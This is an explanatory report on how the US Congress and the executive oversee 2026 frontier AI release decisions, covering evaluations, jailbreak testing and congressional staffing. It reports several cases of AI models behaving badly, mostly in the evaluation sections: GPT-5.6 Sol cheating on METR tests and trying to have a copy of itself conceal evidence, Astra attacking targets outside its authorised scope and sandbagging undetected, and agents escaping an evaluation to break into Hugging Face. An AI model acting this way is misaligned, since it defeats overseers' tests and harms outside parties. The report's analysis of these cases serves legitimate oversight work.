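# How legislatures oversee government and industry decisions to release frontier AI models

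## Who decides whether a frontier AI model is released?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A release decision is a choice to offer the model to the public, give it only to selected customers, hold it back for more work or withdraw it after launch. In the United States, developers (the companies that train the models) have made most of these decisions alone. Since June 2026, the executive (the president and the departments and agencies under him) has also made some of them or pressured the companies that did.

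Congress can pass laws about release decisions, and it can scrutinise the people who make them. This scrutiny is called oversight. A committee that asks the commerce secretary why his department blocked a model is doing oversight, whether or not a bill follows. How much a legislature can do depends on its legislative capacity, which is the staff, expertise, information, time and legal powers it can apply to a task. Capacity does not include the will to use these resources, and a committee with the power to compel testimony may never use it.

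Release decisions became a political subject in 2026 mainly because of computer security. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's Claude Mythos 5 model finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. A bank and a criminal can both use such a model to find vulnerabilities in the bank's systems, so it matters a lot who gets access first.

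### From the end of training to public use

Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share one underlying model, came out on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has heavy safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group.

Once training ends, a developer's own staff measure what the model can do, including dangerous things such as breaking into computer systems. The company then judges whether the results cross thresholds that it set itself and can change. Anthropic publishes its thresholds in a Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI in a Preparedness Framework. Both documents call for stronger protection for models with more dangerous capabilities.

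The next step is work on the safeguards. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them. Among other things, they built classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like harmful hacking. The company tuned the classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent, reasoning that a user who got past them with a small trick would then reach something harmless.

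Outsiders also test the model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, the government body that tests frontier models), several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. They looked for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model past its safeguards, and none of them found a universal jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities.

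The main American government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*, and developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators could see what the underlying model could do. The agreements are voluntary, and Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that this leaves CAISI less than independent of the industry. She has more praise for METR, a nonprofit that also tests models before release, though it too depends on developers for access and takes computing credits from them. Both kinds of tester can tell a developer about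 a problem, but neither can block a release.

After testing, a developer may go straight to general release or begin with limited access. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and, at the same time, Mythos 5 only to partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

| Step | Who can stop the model | Basis in federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tests and company thresholds | The developer's leadership | None; the company applies its own policy |
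| Outside testing | The developer, once it has the results | None; testers work under voluntary agreements |
| Limited access | The developer; executive officials by request | None that binds the developer |
| General release | The developer; executive officials by request | None that binds the developer |
| After release | The developer; the Commerce Department | Export-control law, on a contested reading |

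No federal statute requires a developer to have a model evaluated before release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, lists such a requirement only among proposed bills.

### When the developer decides

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, the company gave the model to select partners so that they could strengthen their defences before the technology spread. Anthropic made this decision itself. Hatheway acknowledges that people saw the decision as responsible, but objects that the public was relying on the discretion of a few executives and that another chief executive might have chosen differently.

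OpenAI made a comparable choice in September. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what its users had authorised. OpenAI was concerned about the model's own behaviour, whereas Anthropic had worried about what people would do with Mythos.

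In both cases the company that held the evidence also made the decision, and outsiders could do little to check whether it had been too cautious or not cautious enough. Such cases are also the most likely to become public, because a developer that holds back an expected product has to explain why, whereas one that releases a model despite a worrying test result may never have to disclose the result.

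### The June 2026 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order asks for government access to new models for 30 days before release, down from 90 days in a draft he abandoned in May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to produce a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmarking process would measure a model's ability to carry out cyber operations and set the level at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose which "trusted partners" would get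 it early.

The order's 30 days run before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public sees it. On paper, three departments share responsibility: the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA, the signals-intelligence service) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency). Commentators often describe the group as led by the NSA, whose director does hold the most important single power, determining which models are covered. Commerce, the parent department of CAISI, has only a consulting role. The test for coverage considers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not be covered.

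Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer limits what officials may do under the order, but it doesn't affect their powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. It required the company to obtain a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

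The affair began when researchers at Amazon found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. It reported that several less capable models, including some from competitors, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers no new capability. But this account comes from the company under restriction, and the government has not published its reasoning, so outsiders cannot weigh the two against each other.

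Two weeks of negotiation followed. On 26 June Commerce let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also refuses more harmless coding requests. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls. An order issued four weeks earlier had disclaimed preclearance, but Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). In a letter to the company, he added that it had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*).

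Published accounts put the length of the suspension at 18 or 19 days, depending on whether they count the export controls or the outage. The export controls ran from 12 to 30 June, which is 18 days. The letter arrived at 5.21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, and 9to5Mac's *Claude Fable 5 cleared to return* reports that the model was available again by 3.30 pm on 1 July, a little under 19 days later. Organisations on the Mythos 5 list waited about two weeks.

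Whether Commerce had the power to do this is unsettled. It used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it now needs a licence to export something. The department has used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, according to Just Security. An analysis in Lawfare found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The fullest objection is in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Export rules do treat the release of technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export. But a person who uses Fable 5 sends prompts and gets answers, without ever seeing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) or its code. Commerce itself wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release. The department's best reply is probably that access leaks the technology through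 distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own system on the answers. The essay finds that reply weak, because the rules exempt ordinary compiled software even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code.

The rule that Commerce cited also concerns military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, but the letter covered all foreign nationals. One company sued on 23 June. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee that no other department had reviewed the decision or needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

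### The GPT-5.6 rollout

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while its competitor's models were still restricted. It had been showing the model to officials for a month and knew it might have to stagger the release. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), it did not expect the government to approve each customer and limit the launch to around 20 partners, as happened when the preview began on 26 June. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both in the White House, had pushed for these restrictions, according to reporting summarised by The Decoder, and Lutnick also telephoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. General release followed on 9 July, once OpenAI had what Fortune (2026) described as a green light from the government. Altman mentioned changes made along the way but did not specify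 them.

OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary and said it should not become "the long-term default". No public legal instrument required it. But the company was deciding whether to agree in the same two weeks that Commerce was keeping a competitor's flagship model offline. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, thinks developers probably decided that resisting would hurt them more than complying. That is an inference about motives, though the timing supports it. It also means that the word "voluntary" in the June order is a poor guide to how much choice a developer has.

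### The unpublished framework and the case for secrecy

Officials finished the federal testing framework by the beginning of August. The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In September, a coalition of groups from left and right asked for it to be published. By then the large companies had read it, but developers of open-source models had mostly been left out of the preview, according to Stan (2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Neither the government nor a developer has to publish a review's results or even disclose that the review took place (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because Altman mentioned it in an interview.

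No published text of the testing framework had come to light by 4 December 2026. On 29 September the administration added a second voluntary arrangement, a one-page White House accord in which six companies promised internal controls, outside audits and review by their boards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) records the president's own description of it as "self-policing". On 3 December officials and the signatories agreed on dates: an external auditor by the end of the year and a first board-level review by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Neither the accord nor the December agreement made the testing framework public.

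There are good reasons to keep part of the evaluation process secret. A benchmark for cyberattack skills is a collection of attack problems, so publishing it would help attackers and let developers train their models specifically to pass it. Evaluators also handle trade secrets and details of unpatched flaws, and the Congressional Research Service warns that storing such material in federal systems would attract hackers.

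De Mooy accepts most of this but replies that it applies only to the methods of assessment. For decades the government has published the thresholds that trigger export controls, such as the key length of encryption software or the performance of a computer chip, while keeping its assessment techniques classified. She wants the same for AI, with public categories of capability that trigger a review, a time limit after which release is the default, a fixed list of possible outcomes, and published criteria for who gets early access. She also wants yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed and with what result.

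De Mooy's argument is strongest on deadlines, outcomes and access. An attacker would probably learn little from knowing that a review may last 30 days, or from the criteria used to put about 100 organisations on an approved list. Thresholds are more difficult. Anyone can read key length off a product, but hacking skill has no agreed unit, and a precise public definition would reveal some of what the test measures. The usual substitute is the amount of computation used in training, which a developer knows in advance. De Mooy calls it only a screen, because later fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous without pushing it over the threshold.

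### Where Congress came in

Congress had no formal part in any of these decisions. The June order does not mention Congress or require agencies to notify it, report to it or give it a copy of the framework. The accord is between the White House and six companies. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra under their own policies, and no account of the Fable suspension or the GPT-5.6 rollout describes a step that depended on Congress.

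Congress's formal contributions came earlier and were general. It passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, which supplied the power that Commerce claimed to be using, and it approved the existing appropriations that agencies must use to carry out the June order. Its other involvement came afterwards, in letters. On 18 June, two days after Bloomberg published the Anthropic directive, House members wrote to Commerce to ask which legal authorities it was based on (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). In August, five Democratic senators wrote to ask what the administration's policy was and to urge a statutory framework, MeriTalk reported.

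## What does a legislature need to know to judge a release decision?

In letters sent in the summer of 2026, members of Congress asked what law and policy the government had based its actions on. To judge whether a release decision was right, a committee also needs the technical evidence the decision-makers had. Developers publish much of this evidence in a system card, a long document that accompanies a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a good example because Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber capability under its own framework.

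### The evidence behind a release

Capability tests measure what a model can do. In cybersecurity, testers give it flawed software or a simulated network and count how often it breaks in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 flaws in a browser component. OpenAI warned that the score might be too high because the flaws were old enough to have appeared in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and got in through another that it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws disclosed after the training data ended, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside tests can give a more cautious picture. OpenAI's own experts reported that Astra broke into the current release of a widely used browser. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tested the model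 before launch, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that Astra solved none in the hardest tier.

A low score can mean that the model lacks a capability or that the testers did not try hard enough to draw it out. This effort, which researchers call elicitation, includes better prompts and tools, more computing time and ways to get around the model's refusals of dangerous requests. OpenAI set a warning level of 80% on a test of 60 questions about the practical laboratory knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Astra's score of 63% looked safe, but it rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer.

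Test results also depend on how long testers let a model run. In December, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had taken control of Zero Energy, a simulated company network, in every run it completed. The median run lasted 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), so a tester who stopped after 40 hours would have recorded a failure at least half the time. A model might also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this and hide it, OpenAI's monitors missed most of the attempts. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model doing so covertly, but this does not show that Astra does.

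Tests of safeguards measure how hard it is to get harmful help from the model or to turn it against its user. In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hid malicious instructions in material such as web pages. Gray Swan, an outside company, allowed 15 attempts per scenario and estimated that attackers would succeed 8.5% of the time, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The two tests used different attacks, but real attackers can also try again, so a success rate per attempt makes safeguards look stronger than they are. UK AISI has measured how long experts take to get past safeguards. Its testers once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, but needed several hours for a later generation of models, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*,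 a British government statement from December 2025. They found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

Someone who steals the model's weights can run it without any of these safeguards, so the security of the model itself is a separate question. For Astra, OpenAI listed encryption, tighter access controls, stricter isolation and monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a task. A committee would also want to know whether anyone had tried to defeat these measures.

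Incident history covers what a model and its predecessors have done in training, testing and use inside the company. In July 2026, AI agents escaped an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then tightened its controls on training and testing. A short list of incidents is hard to interpret. METR (2026), which evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared bad behaviour, including the model's attempts to have another copy of itself conceal evidence. It added that a future model with far fewer visible problems could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

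A company uses a threshold to turn test results into a decision. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The company judges how many systems count as "many" and how hardened they must be. In August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra met the threshold, and in September it concluded that Astra did. It released the model anyway, with stronger safeguards, so crossing a "critical" threshold does not necessarily stop a release. Legal thresholds based on training computation, such as the 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act, are more precise. But Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that newer models also gain ability by reasoning for longer when they answer, which these thresholds may not capture.

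Finally, a committee needs to know who approved the release and whether anyone objected. OpenAI words its cyber finding as "We determined that Astra reaches the Critical level," which makes the company responsible but names no person. For government reviews, De Mooy wants every outcome to come with a written rationale tied to published standards. Committees could ask developers for the same.

| Evidence | What a legislator should ask | A poor answer |
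|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Which results come from outsiders, and how closely did the tests resemble real targets? | A single score with no account of the task |
| Elicitation | How much time and computing did the testers allow, and how did they treat refusals? | "The model failed the test" |
| Safeguards | How long did skilled attackers need to defeat the version that customers will use? | A refusal rate for single attempts |
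| Security of the model | Who could copy the weights, and who has tried to steal them in a test? | A list of security measures |
| Incidents | What has the model done without authorisation, and what did you change afterwards? | "No incidents since launch" |
| Threshold | What result would have stopped the release, and when did you set that limit? | "We followed our framework" |
| Sign-off | Who decided, who disagreed, and where are their reasons written down? | "The company was satisfied" |

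### One model with three scores

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day OpenAI's restricted preview began. It had tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. To find that length, METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for each of a set of software tasks, runs the model on all of them, and fits a curve to show how the success rate falls as the tasks get longer. *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (eWeek, 2026) explains that the horizon refers to human working time, not how long the model runs. A model with a horizon of 11 hours has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person 11 hours.

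GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests. On one task it exploited the test environment to learn about hidden checks on its work, and on another it extracted hidden code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by the model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the model's result depended on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
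|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | METR gave none |

The scores are so far apart because the long tasks have the most influence on where the curve crosses 50%. If cheating counts as success, the crossing point lies well beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. If METR leaves the cheating out, it has no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

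A committee briefing that gave only one of METR's three figures would mislead members even if it quoted the figure correctly, because METR considered none of them a robust measurement. Given 11.3 hours, members would think the model roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, the comparison made in Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Given 270 hours, they would think OpenAI had moved far ahead, with a model that could do tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks. The missing data make the middle figure extremely uncertain, even though it sounds like a sensible compromise.

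There is also no neutral way to choose between them. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is how much work the model does within the rules, but it may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task properly. Someone worried about what the model can achieve by any means might count some of the cheating as skill, although finding an answer key doesn't show that the model can do a job that has no key.

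METR did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol was significantly beyond other leading models or could fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so a committee would need to see those scores as well. The committee would also need to know the terms of METR's work. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed and approved the published text. METR said that the review did not change its conclusions, but also that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

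Models also cheat on tests other than METR's. The Decoder reported that UK AISI found cheating in all five models it checked in its cyber tests, at rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Any capability score for a current model should therefore come with the number of cheating attempts and the rule for scoring them.

### A test with the safeguards off

On 28 September UK AISI published results from a test it ran on GPT-6 Astra before the model's release. It gave the model difficult security exercises in a simulation that involved no real systems. It then counted how often the model completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against targets outside the exercise. Astra did this in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks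 despite being told not to* (2026).

AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers that are supposed to block such activity in the public version. The 29.2% therefore describes how the underlying model behaves in a demanding situation without that layer of protection, not how often a customer's copy of Astra will attack strangers. AISI would have had to repeat the test with the classifiers on to get a rate for the public version. The figure is still relevant to the released product, because users may find ways past the classifiers and OpenAI planned to relax some restrictions for approved defenders.

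Instructions also made a large difference. In earlier AISI figures, included in OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra also often suspected that it was in a simulation. If it attacked only because it believed nothing was real, the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave on real networks. But AISI noted that other models have wrongly described real environments as simulated before acting outside their limits.

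OpenAI's launch announcement suggested the opposite. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, Gooding reports. Both results can be correct because the tests put the models in different situations. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a one-page summary, lists Astra's greater respect for boundaries and leaves out the AISI finding, which is in the full system card. A member who read only the summary would not know to ask about the conflict.

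### Which expertise to hold and which to borrow

To read a test report, a person must know what the measure means and check how uncertain the result is and whether the safeguards were on. Criticising a test's design takes more experience, preferably of building one. To run the test, an institution needs a technical team, secure computers and the model itself.

A legislature has to be able to interpret the report on a model without relying on outsiders. A member questioning a witness has a few minutes and cannot consult a university about an evasive answer before asking the next question. The people in companies and departments who could interpret the report are often the people whose decision is under scrutiny. Each committee that handles release decisions needs someone on its staff with this skill, though not every legislator does.

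Academics and rival testers can do much of the work of criticizing test design, but a legislature also needs a few people of its own who have built evaluations. Without them, it cannot tell good critics from bad ones, or judge how far critics' contracts with developers limit what they can say. The faults in a test are often small and technical. OpenAI retired one biology test partly because early versions of the model worked out the number of correct answers from a variable's name. In AISI's Zero Energy test, a misconfigured router gave the models an easier starting position than intended. The testers disclosed both faults, and an outsider would probably have needed the detailed logs to find them.

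A legislature should leave running the tests to others. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, with help from a security company and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The work is also risky. In July, AISI detected data leaving a test system through an anonymity network, and found that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A congressional laboratory would take on the same risk to duplicate work that specialists already do.

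Those specialists could come from the executive. Government testers already receive models with safeguards removed, can compare the results with classified intelligence about attackers, and have built the testing facilities. Each additional institution with access increases the risk that a model or a dangerous finding will leak. AISI's record suggests that a government tester can publish results that embarrass a developer, or even the tester itself.

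But if Congress relied on CAISI, it would be depending on one part of the executive branch for evidence to judge another. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which suspended Fable 5. De Mooy notes that, days after the president signed the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. CAISI also needs developers' goodwill to get access to models.

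On balance, Congress should use the executive's tests but interpret the results itself. To do so, it would need the full results, including the test conditions and failed runs. For important decisions, it would also need a second set of results from a tester outside the US government. If the two testers disagree, as OpenAI and AISI did over Astra, committee staff would at least know where to start asking questions.

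### What more experts would not provide

Congress would still face some obstacles no matter how many engineers it hired. Members have access to classified material, such as the government's benchmarking under the June order, by virtue of their office, but their staff need security clearances. An expert without a clearance could not read the benchmarking results.

Access to unreleased models is scarce even for professional testers. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The model rarely misbehaved, but at the highest effort setting about half of its samples showed awareness that it was being tested. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way. Timing can also make good evidence less useful. Astra had been on the market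 for two weeks when AISI published its Zero Energy result, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, though AISI had tested a pre-release version.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle for any single test. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. But testers must repeat runs, compare models and give each model enough time. AISI has also found that raising the computing limit changes both the capability measured and how fast frontier models appear to improve. A legislature that ran its own tests on a small budget could therefore consistently underestimate what the models can do.

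Testing cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI reported that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but was harder to monitor because its written reasoning revealed less when it did misbehave. The company decided that the improvement justified a release. Engineers can estimate both changes, but they have no special authority to decide how much added difficulty in monitoring is acceptable in exchange for better behaviour, or whether software maintainers who never chose to use Astra should bear some of the risk. Those are political judgements, and at present a developer's executives make most of them.

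## How much technical expertise does Congress have?

Congress employs few people with the training to interpret a frontier model's test results. Only 2% of its staff have a doctorate, according to *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress*, a 2023 report by Maya Kornberg and Martha Kinsella of the Brennan Center at New York University's law school. Doctorates are a crude measure of this expertise, because many are in unrelated fields and many people who build AI evaluations don't have one. But Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that runs AI policy courses for congressional staff, also sees a shortage. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, he describes "a dearth of technical talent overall, but especially on the right".

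### Who works for Congress

Most House staff work for individual members. Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, counted 6,680 people in members' offices, about 15 per office. Only eight or nine of them work in Washington, including press staff and schedulers, so an aide who covers AI usually covers several other subjects too. Hammond says aides come to him knowing only that their boss "wants to do something on AI".

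Committees have more room for specialists. House committees had 1,170 staff in 2023, including 88 on Energy and Commerce, 44 on Science and 35 on Intelligence. Each total covers both parties' staff and every subject the committee handles, so each party on the Science Committee probably has only a few people who can spend much time on frontier models.

Support agencies, the nonpartisan bodies that work for Congress, employ more experts. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which had 609 employees in 2015, answers members' questions and writes briefings. CRS no longer lends its experts to committees, but the House Appropriations Committee has looked at restoring the practice.

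The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits and studies federal programmes, usually when Congress asks. Its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team is the closest thing Congress has to its own technical staff. The team grew from 49 people in 2019 to 129 in 2022 and 157 in August 2023, with plans for 165 the following year. It produced 46 technology assessments and short explainers between 2019 and 2022. The team covers all of science and technology, and only some of its staff can work on AI. In Transformer, Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a former Congressional Research Service employee, calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress closed in 1995.

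GAO is better suited to studying a release decision afterwards than to advising on it at the time. The restriction of Fable 5 lasted 18 days, which was too short for a full study, but GAO could still examine how the department reached the decision and whether its reasons were sound.

Congress could once also secure independent expertise by placing it in an agency whose leaders the president could not dismiss at will. The Supreme Court ended that arrangement in June 2026 with *Trump v. Slaughter*, as *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) explains. Congress therefore has more reason to employ experts itself.

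### How far staff numbers have fallen

The R Street Institute's *Republicans' cognitive dissonance about Congress* reports that committee staff are 33% below their 1994 level and support-agency staff are 39% below. Congressional Research Service staff counts support the committee figure for the House, but the support-agency figure is harder to confirm.

House committees had 1,947 staff in 1994 and 1,298 in 2016, a fall of one third. By 2023 the number was 40% below the 1994 level, but part of the later drop comes from a change in method. Petersen counted staff from House telephone directories, and after 2020 he counted each person only once even if several offices listed them, which removed about 250 entries a year across the whole House. If all of those entries had belonged to committees, the fall from 1994 to 2023 would be 27%, so R Street's 33% is a fair estimate.

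But R Street's figure covers both chambers. Total Senate staff grew by 22% between 1987 and 2022, according to *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* (Petersen and Wolanin, 2023). That total includes senators' home-state offices and gives little information about committees.

Almost all of the decline in House committee staff came between 1994 and 1995, when a new Republican majority took over and committees lost 689 staff. Their numbers then stayed fairly level for 25 years. The shortage goes back to one political decision that later majorities of both parties left in place.

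According to the Brennan Center report, GAO lost nearly 35% of its staff between 1994 and 2015, and CRS lost more than 27%. No average of those two numbers can reach R Street's 39%, which may include the Office of Technology Assessment or other agencies, or cover different years. Until someone can reproduce the 39%, the separate figures for GAO and CRS are safer to use.

### The budgets for fiscal 2027

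Congress spends about 0.4% of the government's discretionary budget on the legislative branch. After inflation, the branch received more in fiscal 2026 ($7.26 billion) than in 2010 ($6.69 billion), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026). But much of the money pays for security and buildings. The Capitol Police received $852.4 million in 2026, more than the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

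| Budget, in millions of dollars | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for 2027 | House committee's bill for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | 811.9 | 860.1 | 611.9 |
| CRS | 136.1 | 140.1 | 139.7 |
| House committees, except Appropriations | 184.8 | 210.7 | 174.8 |
| House members' offices | 850.0 | 929.0 | 900.0 |

The House bill would increase funding for members' offices but cut it for the committees and GAO, which do most of the oversight. GAO would lose a quarter of its budget. The bill would also bar GAO from suing the executive for withholding appropriated money unless both chambers first voted to allow the lawsuit. GAO has been investigating the administration over such withholding, which made it a White House target, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee approved the bill 34 to 28 in May,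 after rejecting an amendment to give GAO more money.

Democrats on the committee claim in their *FY27 Legislative Branch Summary* that the cut to GAO's budget would eliminate more than 1,000 jobs. That is nearly a third of the roughly 3,170 people GAO employed in 2020, a larger share than the budget would lose. The estimate could be right if GAO's other costs are hard to reduce, but it comes from the bill's opponents.

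The Senate's Republican-led Appropriations Committee released its own bill on 12 November. It would give GAO nearly 6% more than in 2026, about what the agency requested, according to Heller's *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (2026). Neither version is law. A stopgap keeps spending close to 2026 levels until 11 December, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). On 20 November, Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) described the talks as deadlocked.

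The House figure is probably a poor forecast of GAO's final budget. A year earlier, House Republicans proposed cutting GAO by nearly half, according to Roll Call's *GAO, Library of Congress avoid cuts in Legislative Branch bill* (2025), but its budget stayed the same. Still, an agency threatened with large cuts two years in a row may hesitate to hire specialists it might have to dismiss.

### Why specialists are hard to keep

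In 2026 the average House member's office had about $1.9 million for staff, rent, travel and mail. If it spent everything on salaries, 15 people would earn an average of about $127,000. The same calculation for House committees gives about $179,000 per person. Both figures are upper limits and divide 2026 money by 2023 staff numbers, but they suggest that a committee is more likely than a member to be able to hire an experienced engineer. Neither can match the salaries and stock that AI companies offer. The British government had the same problem and exempted UK AISI from the usual civil-service pay limits.

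Kornberg and Kinsella connect low pay with high turnover. Some who leave become lobbyists, and a Republican on the House Science Committee said lobbyists often "have experience working on a committee or working on the Hill". Former aides know what a member needs before a hearing and can supply it from their client's point of view. Learning to read system cards also makes an aide more attractive to the companies that write them.

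Staff turnover is especially harmful to AI oversight because much of the evidence makes sense only when compared with earlier documents. An aide who has read three of OpenAI's system cards can notice that the company has dropped a test or changed a threshold. Even a capable replacement would have to read the earlier cards first.

### The fellowships

Several outside programmes try to give Congress more technical expertise. TechCongress puts technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places people with expertise in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies. FAI's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship trains mid-career people who already work in Congress or the administration, so it adds knowledge but not staff.

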